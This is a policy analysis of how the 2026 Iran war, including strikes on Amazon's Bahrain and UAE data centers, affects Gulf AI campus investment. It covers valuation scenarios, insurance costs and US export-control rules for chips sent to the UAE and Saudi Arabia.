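On 15 September, Amazon acknowledged that it could not restore data and resources held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised news about Bahrain in early 2027. *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) also reports that the damage had forced customers to move their work to other regions. Amazon said most had moved before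 the losses became permanent, some by using backups.

Amazon's notices do not separate the damage done in March and April from the damage done in July. The drones alone may have made the Bahrain data unrecoverable, or the missiles may have destroyed equipment that Amazon could still have saved in June. The public evidence doesn't show which happened, which makes it harder to judge how much harm a few cheap drones can do.

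The United States and Iran exchanged strikes again around the start of September. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that work on the Abu Dhabi campus continued, and that state-backed companies had added measures to protect workers at the peak of the war.

The conflict was still unresolved on 4 December. The United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Trump had said he would not decide on new strikes until the new year, according to Pavithran, Menon and Lacsina in *Live updates*. For the second night in a row, Saudi air defenses had just intercepted a Houthi cruise missile aimed at Riyadh. Nothing suggests that the missiles were meant for Humain's data centers in the city, but they renew the threat described in the 2025 Cipher Brief column, this time in Saudi Arabia.

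### Why Iran attacked data centers

RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose. Iran had struck other Gulf targets fairly precisely, and a data center is a large target for a Shahed drone. A nearby strike caused the first damage in Bahrain, so intent is less clear there, although Iran's Fars news agency said the facility was the target. A local commander may have made the decision without orders from Tehran.

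#### Military use of commercial clouds

Iran says it attacked the data centers because they served its enemies. Fars said the Bahrain attack was meant to identify their role in American military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its computing on AWS, and several news organizations reported that it used Anthropic's AI model Claude, which runs on AWS, to identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran. Kallenborn told Kahn that data centers will attract more physical and digital attacks if they become critical hubs for military information.

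Responsible Statecraft states that the cloud used by Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for the war. But the US military's use of AWS does not show that this work ran in the UAE or Bahrain, because Amazon has data centers in many countries and can move work between them. RUSI thinks Iran very probably did not know whether the sites handled military work, and so could not have been confident that attacking them would weaken American forces.

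The July attack fits this explanation even less well, because Amazon's public service at the Bahrain facility had been offline since April. The IRGC called the facility the "digital eye" of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and Iran may have believed that the military still used the equipment. Iran had also said it was retaliating for Darkhovin, and a well-known American site would serve that purpose whether or not it was running.

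#### Economic pressure

Gulf governments have spent heavily to persuade technology companies that their countries are safe to invest in. RUSI argues that drone strikes damage this reputation, use up scarce air defense missiles and make people feel the effects of the war when they can't pay for things or reach their bank accounts. American technology companies also drive much of the US stock market, so attacking them puts some pressure on Trump.

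Shaimaa Al-Mursi, a specialist on Iran, told The New Arab that Tehran wants to shift the cost of the war onto Silicon Valley so that the companies will lobby Washington to keep their Gulf data centers separate from military work. This would explain why Iran kept attacking a region that was already offline, since further attacks could still threaten future investment. But there is no direct evidence that Iranian commanders had lobbying in mind.

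#### Symbols of alliance with Washington

In *Responsible Statecraft*, Muhammad Saad argues that the data centers became targets because they showed which side the Gulf states had chosen. To get American chips, G42 and Humain had to give up Huawei hardware and Chinese technology platforms, which Saad calls a loyalty test. On this view, Iran put G42 on its target list because the company had complied. Chavez, however, describes G42's break with its Chinese partners as voluntary, although influenced by geopolitics.

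Iran's treatment of Chinese interests gives the argument some support. Middle East Eye reported in April that Iran shut Western-affiliated ships out of the Strait of Hormuz but let some vessels from China, Russia, India and Pakistan through. RUSI notes that Alibaba and other Chinese companies also have data centers in the Gulf, and that hitting any foreign company's site could have frightened investors. If Iran chose to hit only American sites, economic pressure on the Gulf can't be the whole explanation.

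Iran's choice of American companies doesn't show whether its motive is the alliance or military use, because the same companies work for the Pentagon. If the motive is military use, keeping military work off the Stargate UAE campus might reduce the danger, provided that Iran believed it. If Iran is attacking the alliance or the Gulf's reputation, the campus is a natural target whatever runs on it, because it is the best-known product of the 2025 deals. The April video named the campus before any of its capacity was running, which fits the second possibility better.

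The legal position is also unclear. The laws of war protect a data center that serves only civilians, but one that also does military work can be a lawful target only if the expected military gain outweighs the harm to civilians, which can include lost data and failures in essential services. RUSI doubts that an attacker can apply these tests reliably, because cloud companies do not publish which customers use which building. Even if lawyers settle the principle, operators may get little protection in practice.

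### Destroyed equipment and lost control

Aschenbrenner feared that the UAE might seize American chips, which would transfer computing power from the United States to the UAE. Iran's attacks on Amazon instead destroyed or disabled equipment without giving Iran any of it. Amazon's announcement also concerned data that nobody could restore, rather than data that Iran had copied.

Amazon remained the operator throughout. It decided when to tell customers to leave and is now replacing equipment in the UAE while working with the authorities there. A company that still controls a damaged site needs money, parts and safe access to repair it, whereas after a seizure it would need the host government to give the site back.

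The strikes are an imperfect guide to an attack on an AI campus, because they damaged ordinary cloud data centers. Much of the value of those centers lay in customers' data and services people used every day. Many customers could move to another Amazon region, and those with backups could recover their files.

An AI developer could protect its model weights in the same way, by keeping a copy elsewhere. Moving the work would be harder because few companies have enough spare chips to replace a large cluster. A strike on a finished campus might therefore disrupt the public less than the March attack did, but disable far more computing power.

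## How much does the war weaken the case for building in the Gulf?

Analysts have drawn different conclusions from the war. In May 2026, Soliman argued that Iran's attacks had left the Gulf's attractions for AI intact. Seventeen days later, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated in a Carnegie paper that a long war would push the UAE from first place to sixth among ten countries competing for AI data centers. Both could be right about the same campus, because Soliman was writing mainly about governments that want the campuses for national reasons, while the Carnegie paper is about companies that want a return on their money.

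### The optimistic reading

Soliman's case is that the war has not changed the Gulf's capital, energy or geography.

The capital comes from Gulf states that see AI as their future after oil and can wait decades for a return. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026 alone, so Soliman overstates his case when he says no other class of investor is paying the $30–50 billion that a gigawatt of compute costs. His point about patience is better. South Korea, Taiwan and Ukraine all built up strategic industries under threat or attack, and he expects the Gulf governments to do the same.

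Those examples show what a threatened government will do, but the campuses also need foreign operators, who can go elsewhere. Taiwan's chip factories are very hard to replace, whereas a data center in Texas can run most of the same workloads as one in Abu Dhabi. Soliman accepts that American hyperscalers answer to shareholders and have less tolerance for damage and long outages.

The Gulf also still has cheap energy, although Soliman warns that Iranian strikes on power plants could change that. The advantage is limited, because in the Carnegie model electricity costs an American data center less than 5% of its yearly revenue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also cite research from GovAI, an AI policy institute, that found no substantial cost advantage for the UAE over the United States.

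The argument from geography is stronger, because war does not change the Gulf's proximity to South Asia. A request from South Asia takes 25–40 milliseconds to reach a Gulf data center and return, compared with 150–200 for one on the US East Coast. It is less clear how much customers will pay for a shorter delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the delay matters little for most AI use today, but expect it to matter more for live translation and industrial robots.

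DGA Group reached its optimistic view on 10 March, less than two weeks into the war. It noted that there had been no significant capital flight and that Emirati share prices had begun to recover. It expected that, once the fighting stopped, the Gulf's money, energy and land would outweigh the danger and most investors would keep seeing the risk as manageable. It also warned that continuing volatility could change investors' minds and that foreign engineers might stay away.

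Ten days of share prices are weak evidence about projects that take years. The consultancy also predicted that the region's technology infrastructure would be resilient in 2026. A month later Amazon's whole Bahrain cloud region was offline, and in September the company could not say when service would return.

### How the Carnegie model values a data center

Phillips-Robins and colleagues value the same 100-megawatt data center in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. They assume that a hyperscaler pays for it, fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips and replaces them every four years. They also assume that each chip earns about $10 an hour at first and is busy 70% of the time. Some data centers generate their own power while they wait for a grid connection and others just wait, so the published results average the two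 cases.

The American version is worth about $10 billion over its life. About 80% of the building cost is chips and other computing equipment, which sell for similar prices everywhere. The time it takes to start operating varies much more from country to country.

| Change to a US data center | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
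| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

The model's 6% yearly discount explains most of the cost of delay. A business worth $10 billion today is worth about $9.43 billion if everything happens a year later. That loss of about $570 million is close to the model's figure. In practice a delay can cost more, because a company that develops its own AI models may fall behind its rivals while it waits.

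Before the war, the estimated time from project approval to first operation was 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The UAE ranked first, with a value 3.5%, or about $350 million, higher than that of the United States. Starting two months earlier would be worth only about $90 million at the model's rate, so most of the UAE's lead over the United States presumably comes from other differences, such as taxes.

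The 22-month estimate for the UAE is also less certain than the 24-month estimate for the US. The US estimate draws on 20 projects in Epoch AI's database. According to the paper's notes, the UAE estimate relies largely on Epoch AI's projection for Stargate UAE, a site that is not yet running.

### A short war and a long one

Phillips-Robins and colleagues left the war out of their main ranking and modeled its effects separately. The last line of the table converts their percentages into dollars, using the $10 billion value of the American data center.

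| | No war | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added construction time | None | 6 months | 12 months |
| Time to first operation in the UAE | 22 months | 28 months | 34 months |
| Rise in building costs other than computing equipment | None | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital cost | None | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with the US | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |
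| Gap in dollars | $350 million more | $170 million less | $780 million less |

Compared with a UAE at peace, the short war costs about $520 million and the long one about $1.13 billion. A year's delay costs about $550 million, roughly half of the long war's total. Insurance and more expensive construction make up the rest. The UAE ranks sixth with those costs and a 12-month delay, but would rank fourth without them, even if the delay were 18 months.

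Even in the long-war scenario, a data center would be worth about $9.2 billion. On these assumptions, building in the UAE would still be very profitable, and the war would mainly make other countries more attractive. A company that could not find power elsewhere might still build in the UAE.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the war estimates highly uncertain because good data on the war's effects are scarce. They have moderate to low confidence in their construction times outside the United States. The dollar values also depend heavily on what the business is worth after its twelfth year, so the gap between the two scenarios is more informative than either value alone.

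### Can air defenses protect a campus?

Soliman calls the defense of AI data centers "eminently feasible", based on the record up to 6 May. By then Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles, of which 150 (about 6.8%) hit, and 5,208 drones, of which 253 (about 4.9%) hit.

Those are good results for a country under attack, but a single campus might face many drones at once. If 50 drones attack and each independently has a 4.9% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one gets through is about 92% (1 − 0.951^50).

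| Drones sent at one site | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 20 | 63% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

To keep the chance of any hit from 50 drones below 10%, the defenses would have to stop about 99.8% of them.

But drones in the same attack do not succeed or fail independently, because they may follow one route past the same radar and face the same interceptors. In the extreme case, either all 50 get through or none do. The chance of at least one hit is then only 4.9%, but a successful attack lands 50 drones instead of an average of two or three. Both cases average 2.4 hits per attack. A real attack would fall somewhere in between, and defenders who run short of interceptors would stop fewer of the later drones.

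An average over every target in the region is also a poor guide to one site. The air base near Stargate UAE may make the site better protected than most places, but Iran would probably plan an attack on a chosen target more carefully than an average launch. Soliman's figures don't include cruise missiles, which Iran said it used against Amazon in July. He also counts every weapon that did not hit as intercepted, although some may have crashed or missed.

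One hit would not necessarily destroy a campus with many buildings. But defenses that stopped 95% of drones did not prevent the loss of Amazon's data centers, which happened during the period the figures cover. Soliman himself notes that the Gulf states had not designed these defenses to protect gigawatt-scale data centers, and he expects the advantage to shift between attackers and defenders over time.

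### Insurance and staff

Insurers raised prices more than the Carnegie scenarios assume. An executive at the insurance broker Aon, quoted in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026), said that a $100 million policy against war and terrorism cost $250,000 a year before the war and $5 million in early April. The April price is 5% of the insured sum, while Carnegie's long-war scenario assumes 1%.

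At Soliman's price of $30–50 billion per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt data center costs $3–5 billion. Insuring its full value against war would cost $30–50 million a year at a 1% rate and $150–250 million at 5%. If the 5% rate lasted for the model's twelve years, the premiums would have a present value of $1.3–2.1 billion before tax, which is more than the entire loss in the long-war scenario.

The quoted price probably won't last that long, since such prices usually fall when fighting stops. The quote is also for a fairly small policy, and it was given when insurers had just seen drones hit data centers. No later price for buildings is public. *War-risk insurance braces for prolonged elevated premiums as Hormuz ceasefire buckles* (Recamara, 2026) reports that shipping premiums for the Strait of Hormuz were still near record highs in late June, which suggests that insurers did not trust the ceasefire.

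The price also gives a rough idea of the risk that insurers saw. If the policy paid out only when a site was destroyed, an insurer charging a 5% yearly premium would break even at one loss every 20 years, compared with one every 400 years at the pre-war price. A 5% yearly risk adds up to almost a one-in-five chance of loss over the four-year life of a set of chips. Insurers probably put the risk of destruction below 5%, because premiums also cover partial damage and profit, and they rise when few insurers are willing to take the business.

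Developers could not fully insure some sites at any price. Before the war, they could insure a single property for up to $3 billion, according to Hoffman. That is a tenth of the cost of Stargate UAE, and insurers have since lowered their limits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the chief executive of Constellation Energy asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. Constellation supplies power to American data centers, so it would gain if companies built in the United States instead.

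The cost of staffing problems is harder to estimate. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that some developers in the Middle East have changed their rules on working in person, and that salaries may have to include hazard pay. The war has also disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which receive building materials. The war scenarios include these problems only as slower and more expensive construction. The model does not include the revenue a finished campus would lose if engineers refused to work there.

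### What investors and companies have done

No American partner has publicly withdrawn from the Abu Dhabi campus or from Humain's projects. The fullest account of what the partners have done is *Gulf Data Center Projects Move Ahead Despite War Risks* (2026), the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's Arabic version of a September Bloomberg report.

| Company | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Khazna, the G42-backed developer of the Abu Dhabi site | Still planned to start the first 200 megawatts in the fourth quarter |
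| Humain | Sought an initial $2.5 billion from investors; said its plan for more than 6 gigawatts was on schedule |
| Amazon | Promised up to 50 megawatts in the first Saudi "AI Zone" by 2028 |
| Microsoft | Planned to open its Saudi cloud region to customers in November |
| OpenAI | Reported good progress in the UAE, after scaling back other foreign Stargate sites |

Khazna also said it had seen no slowdown in demand or in customers' confidence. *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a newswire release carried by IT Business Net on 17 November, still gave 2026 as the year for the first 200 megawatts. Neither statement is independent evidence of progress on the site.

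The 50 megawatts Amazon has promised would run about 25,000 chips, or about a sixth of the 150,000 it announced with Humain and Nvidia before the war. This assumes about 2 kilowatts per chip, the ratio implied by Just Security's estimate for the Abu Dhabi campus. Only the 50 megawatts has a date, but this doesn't prove that Amazon has cut its plans, because more capacity could follow after 2028.

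OpenAI's choice supports the optimists more directly, since it kept its plans for Abu Dhabi while shrinking those elsewhere. But money may explain the choice better than safety does. G42 pays for the buildings in Abu Dhabi, and Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that Gulf funds were discussing a share in a $20–30 billion financing round for OpenAI. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that in July MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, raised $49 billion for AI deals. American AI companies that need this money have a reason to stay that is largely unrelated to the risk to any site.

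Other investors have been more cautious. In May, Soliman found that most American technology companies were silent about their plans and some of them were waiting, although the Canadian investor Brookfield confirmed a $20 billion data center partnership in Qatar. By September, an adviser at FTI Capital Advisors told Bloomberg that local investors were undeterred, while some foreign investors were carrying on much as before and others were waiting. Speakers at a June forum said major companies "aren't going to walk away" (Combs, 2026, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*), but companies can stay in a region and still build their next data center elsewhere.

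*The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (Semafor, 2026) reported that in March, investors and analysts expected Europe to gain as businesses spread their data over more locations, and thought the UAE might look abroad for sites. Winston Ma, an investor and New York University professor, expects the hyperscalers to redraw their global networks as a hedge. He told Bloomberg that without long-term commitments from them, the Gulf's giant projects could become high-tech real estate without servers.

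The lack of cancellations is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost all of the region's planned data centers were still at the design stage in October, according to MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026). Future delays will also be harder to blame on Iran. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) reports that President Trump has since warned companies that build abroad, which adds a political risk from Washington to $153 billion of planned projects.

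### Which reading fits the evidence so far

Soliman and DGA Group were right that the Gulf governments would keep building and that their main American partners would stay. But both expected investment to recover once the fighting stopped, which it hasn't. *Iran's Forces Attack Bahrain and Kuwait After US Hits Iranian Ports* (Choukeir, Abdallah and Elwelly, 2026) reports that Iran attacked the two countries in July after American strikes on its ports and cities. *New Attacks in Hormuz and Saudi Test Nerves* (Ghobari and Abdallah, 2026) reports that attackers hit a Saudi oil pipeline and ships in the Gulf in September. The war has lasted long enough to count as the long war in the Carnegie scenarios.

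The delay to construction is not yet visible. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that in peacetime a project's first chips start running 22 months after it is announced. The Abu Dhabi campus was announced in May 2025, so its first chips would be running in March 2027. The short-war scenario would move that to September 2027 and the long-war scenario to March 2028. An empty campus in December 2026 is therefore late by OpenAI's schedule but not by theirs. Builders had also been at work for months before the war began, so even if the chips start running on time, that would be little evidence of how the war will affect projects that begin now.

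The comparison with the United States also leaves out the Emiratis' political motives and the American companies' need for chips, which might matter most to the two sides. The model assumes that an American hyperscaler pays for everything, but in Abu Dhabi G42 pays much of the bill. Emirati owners would bear most of the cost of delays, insurance and repairs, and they have political reasons to accept it. OpenAI and Oracle would lose less money than the model implies, but if a strike disabled the site, they would still lose the use of the chips, which an insurance payment would not quickly replace during a shortage.

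The model also uses the same revenue for every country, so it cannot test Soliman's point about distance. A 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to a data center's value. If customers in South Asia and East Africa paid 5% more for faster answers, a UAE data center in a long war would be worth about $10 billion, the same as the American one. If customers demanded a discount because their service might fail, its value would fall further below the American one's. Amazon's Gulf customers have had to move their work to other regions, which makes a discount more plausible than it was before March.

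On the evidence up to early December 2026, the war has done little to stop campuses that Gulf states are paying for, and the caution in the Carnegie paper applies better to new sites. An American company spending its own money there now faces expensive insurance with limited cover, and air defenses that have already failed to protect Amazon. The UAE's estimated advantage over the United States was only 3.5% before the war, and even the short-war scenario would erase it.

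## What have Congress and US agencies concluded and required?

In dealing with the Gulf campuses, members of Congress and the US Commerce Department have focused mainly on keeping American technology from China, both before the war with Iran and since. The US government's main tool is the export licence, and it has changed its policy on who needs one several times since January 2025. The war influenced the biggest of those changes, the July 2026 rule for the UAE.

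### The 2024 letter on Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion partnership with G42. On 10 July two Republican committee chairs, Michael McCaul of House Foreign Affairs and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, wrote about the deal to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. They suggested that it might be one of the most consequential American technology investments in the Middle East in decades (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024).

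House committee chairs McCaul and Moolenaar wanted the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, to examine G42's ties to China. Their request, set out in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Moolenaar Underscore Potential Risks, Request Intelligence Briefing*, covered G42's subsidiaries and affiliates and any links to the Chinese Communist Party, the army or the rest of the Chinese state. According to The Japan Times (2024), the two chairs also asked for a briefing before Microsoft's partnership with G42 reached its second phase, in which Microsoft would transfer restricted chips and model weights. The timing mattered because a government cannot recall weights once someone has copied them, even if it stops future chip shipments.

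The letter was about diversion and cited G42's Chinese connections as the warning sign. It requested information rather than a ban. No public version of the assessment is known, but House Oversight Democrats later wrote that the intelligence agencies had raised the same concern, that chips sold to G42 could end up serving the Chinese military or intelligence services.

### The limits in the AI Diffusion Rule

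The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer than any other official document to a judgement of how much American compute could safely be located in one foreign country. It let eighteen close allies buy chips with few restrictions, allowed almost no sales to China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, and limited sales to everyone else, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

A large American cloud company could apply for a trusted status that let it build data centers without seeking a license for each one. In return, it could put no more than 7% of its total compute in any one middle-group country. A qualifying company based in a middle-group country, such as G42, could import up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027.

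Both limits would have been tight for the Abu Dhabi campus. Epoch AI expects about 253,000 H100-equivalents from the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. To run all of them within the 7% limit, a single American company would have needed about 3.6 million H100-equivalents worldwide (253,000 ÷ 0.07). For the full gigawatt, with about 2 million H100-equivalents, the company would have needed nearly 29 million worldwide.

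G42's reported share of the May 2025 deal was 100,000 chips a year, which would be equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. At that rate, the company would have passed its limit under the rule early in the second year. By the end of 2027 it would have had the equivalent of 750,000 H100s, more than twice what the rule allowed.

The 7% limit would have reduced the damage from any of the four triggers. A company that lost all its chips in the UAE to a seizure, a coup or a missile would still have had at least 93% of its compute. This protection was largely incidental, because the Biden administration mainly wanted to keep advanced chips out of China and to keep the most advanced AI work in the United States and allied countries.

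The limit would have done less to reduce a host's leverage. If every large American company had used its full allowance in the UAE, the country would have hosted 7% of their combined compute, possibly enough to give it the OPEC-like power that Phillips-Robins and colleagues fear.

The rule would also have put certain model weights under export control for the first time, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. An American company would have needed permission to send the weights of some advanced models abroad, in addition to permission for the chips.

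The rule's requirements were never tested, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would drop the rule. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, and approved companies would have had until January 2026 to meet some of the security requirements. The administration argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. American companies and several allies had also protested.

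The administration promised a replacement, but the old text remained in the regulations for another year and a half. The department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), formally repealed it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

### The conditions on the November 2025 licences

The end of the Diffusion Rule removed the overall limits on chip sales to the Gulf just as President Trump was announcing his deals, though an older rule still required a licence for every shipment. Moolenaar warned that month that selling chips to the Gulf without a new rule gave China an opening, and asked for safeguards before any more agreements. Several Democratic senators objected that the administration had promised large numbers of chips without credible assurances that US adversaries could not obtain them.

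The Commerce Department imposed the safeguards through individual licences. When it authorised 35,000 Blackwell chips for G42 and Humain in November 2025, it made the sales subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Just Security. Licences also limited China's remote access to chips in the UAE. The government keeps export licences confidential, so outsiders don't know what security measures the two companies had to take, how often they had to report or what would have counted as a violation.

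Just Security reports that the department approved sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its pledges to invest in the United States. A licence used as leverage for investment is a less reliable sign that officials were satisfied about security, since its timing may have depended on the investment.

### What the July 2026 rule changed

In July 2026 the department replaced most of this case-by-case control in the UAE with a list of approved buyers. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took effect on 10 July and appeared in the Federal Register four days later.

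US export regulations sort countries into groups. The department took the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4, which carry restrictions over concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missiles. It added the UAE to A:5, the group for close allies. Buyers in A:5 countries can use Strategic Trade Authorization, a standing permission that replaces individual licences for many sensitive goods. For the UAE, it covers some military items, satellites and spacecraft, and equipment for oil and gas, desalination and civil nuclear power.

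A separate list governs exports of AI chips. Moving the UAE out of Country Group D:4 would have ended the licence requirement for every buyer there, because the Commerce Department was enforcing it mainly for countries in the D groups. The department therefore wrote an exception for the UAE that kept the requirement for buyers it had not approved.

| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips and servers | Other goods under Strategic Trade Authorization |
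|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes |
| MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company | Licence needed, with a promise of favourable review | No |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed unless approved | Only if approved |

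Only named parties qualify under the rule, according to Morgan Lewis's note on it and Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The UAE therefore has a more limited position than most A:5 countries, although Just Security describes the Emirati government and G42 as having near-unfettered access. But the named parties include G42 and the main American operators, so the restriction does little to limit chips for the Abu Dhabi campus.

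The list also has gaps. The final recipient of the chips and everyone who will use them must be on it, but the purchaser need not be. An unapproved investor could therefore pay for chips that go to G42 or OpenAI. The list does not name Khazna, which is developing the Abu Dhabi site and would need approval only if it received or used the chips itself.

A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an opinion. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The commerce department says it will weigh the company's record and its ability to follow the rules. But approval covers every later shipment, whereas a licence lets officials look again at each order. The department expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year across all kinds of goods, and estimates this will save 25 hours and $950 in paperwork.

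### Why the UAE and not Saudi Arabia?

The administration's reasons for favouring the UAE included military and economic ones. The UAE has been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since September 2024, and it had helped in the war with Iran. It is also the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and has invested more than $1 trillion in the United States.

The third reason was trust in Emirati export controls. The department calls the UAE a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade and keeps an export control officer there to watch for illegal procurement networks. This reason is the most relevant to AI chips, but the department published no figures on inspections or on smuggling it had stopped. Even a hub with good controls can be risky if a great deal of trade passes through it.

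The rule does not mention Saudi Arabia, so there is no official explanation for its exclusion. The defense partnership and the 2025 technology agreement that the department cited are specific to the UAE, and Freifeld notes the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran. The Saudi government's closer technology ties with China may have counted against it. Critics in Congress would point instead to Emirati investments in the Trump family's businesses. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to seek the same treatment and doubts that Washington can keep favoring the UAE over them.

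### What became of the earlier conditions

Just Security's most serious criticism is that the July rule removed the safeguards in the earlier licences, including the limits on Chinese remote access. Just Security adds that the US government now sees less of what happens at the data centers and has less legal authority over them, which could make model weights harder to protect from theft.

The conditions probably also lapsed for chips G42 had already received. Under the general export regulations, a licence's conditions stop binding the exporter and the foreign buyer once the same goods can be shipped without a licence. Humain's conditions were not affected, because Saudi buyers still need licences.

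American law had no general ban that could replace the limits on remote access. BIS decided in 2009 that renting computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US export controls therefore did not bar a foreign data center from renting chips to customers who could not legally import them. For about four months after the July rule, a Chinese company could in principle have rented large amounts of compute from an approved data center in the UAE. Morrison Foerster notes that the department now claims some earlier arrangements of this kind were already illegal, which is contestable. There is no public evidence that G42 or the American companies rented to Chinese customers during those months.

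The department closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the site will provide significant compute to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A data center that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. This control applies to G42 and the American operators in the UAE because the July rule left approved buyers subject to the part of the regulations that contains it.

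The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or about 0.3% of the compute planned for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. The threshold also applies to the total across linked data centers, which makes it harder for an operator to stay below it by spreading a customer's work over several sites.

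Under the new control, data centers can still serve Chinese companies below the threshold, and the department exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use. A Chinese customer could also hide its identity by using a company in another country, although data centers must check who owns or controls their customers. The control covers only access to compute, so it doesn't replace any requirements in the 2025 licences for the chips' physical and digital security. The same November rule abolished the Diffusion Rule's export category for model weights.

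The November rule gives Washington a new way to pressure host governments. The department says it may downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, restrict imports from them or require new licences. The UAE could lose the position it gained in July if it ignored Chinese customers at its data centers.

### The plan to make G42 an American company

G42 and Core42 will lose their approval and have to apply again if they do not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The rule doesn't define that phrase. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. In July, *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), an article in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors.

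According to Just Security, the change would give the US government more oversight of G42's operations. It could also give the UAE more reason not to seize G42's data centers. If the UAE government seized them now, it would be taking them from a company that the president's brother controls, but if Americans owned most of G42, it would be expropriating foreign investors.

G42 could move its legal headquarters to the United States while Sheikh Tahnoun remained chairman, and American shareholders could hold most of the stock with little say in daily decisions. The buildings would remain in Abu Dhabi, within range of Iranian missiles. If G42 also qualified for the list of American companies, it might gain access to the wider range of sensitive goods that it now needs a licence to buy.

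Just Security also questions what Washington received in return for the July rule, since the UAE made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. The administration can point to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), which says the UAE reaffirmed its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. The UAE had already made that promise in 2025, so Just Security's point largely holds. Two of the critique's authors also produced the Carnegie model of data center costs, so the two publications are not independent.

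### Democratic objections in 2026

Democrats began attacking the administration's UAE policy before the July rule. In June 2026, *American National Security for Sale*, a staff report by Senate Banking Democrats, counted at least 10 policy actions that benefited the UAE after Sheikh Tahnoun invested in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The report argues that China benefited too.

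Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, criticised the July rule the same day. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), she linked the licence-free access for G42 to the investment and said that President Trump had gained $263 million from the deal. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Warren also called for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify. It adds that MGX had used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

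Days later, at a House hearing, Representative Bill Keating asked BIS head Jeffrey Kessler whether he had discussed the UAE controls with Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, whose family helped found World Liberty. Kessler declined to comment.

On 5 August, Warren wrote to Lutnick asking for information about the decision. Her letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), mentions reported warnings from Commerce Department staff. Two weeks later, Reps. Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, both senior House Democrats, sent Lutnick a similar letter, according to Kamlager-Dove's *Kamlager-Dove, Meeks Demand Answers from Lutnick on Trump's Financial Interests* (2026). They doubted that G42 had adequate safeguards against diversion to China, and asked how the department had reviewed the UAE's status, what criteria it had used and whether political influence had played a part.

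The accusation of a conflict of interest is a reason to distrust the administration's judgement, but it doesn't show how likely diversion is, because officials could have approved a safe buyer for bad reasons. The department could answer the more technical questions by publishing its review of G42's safeguards.

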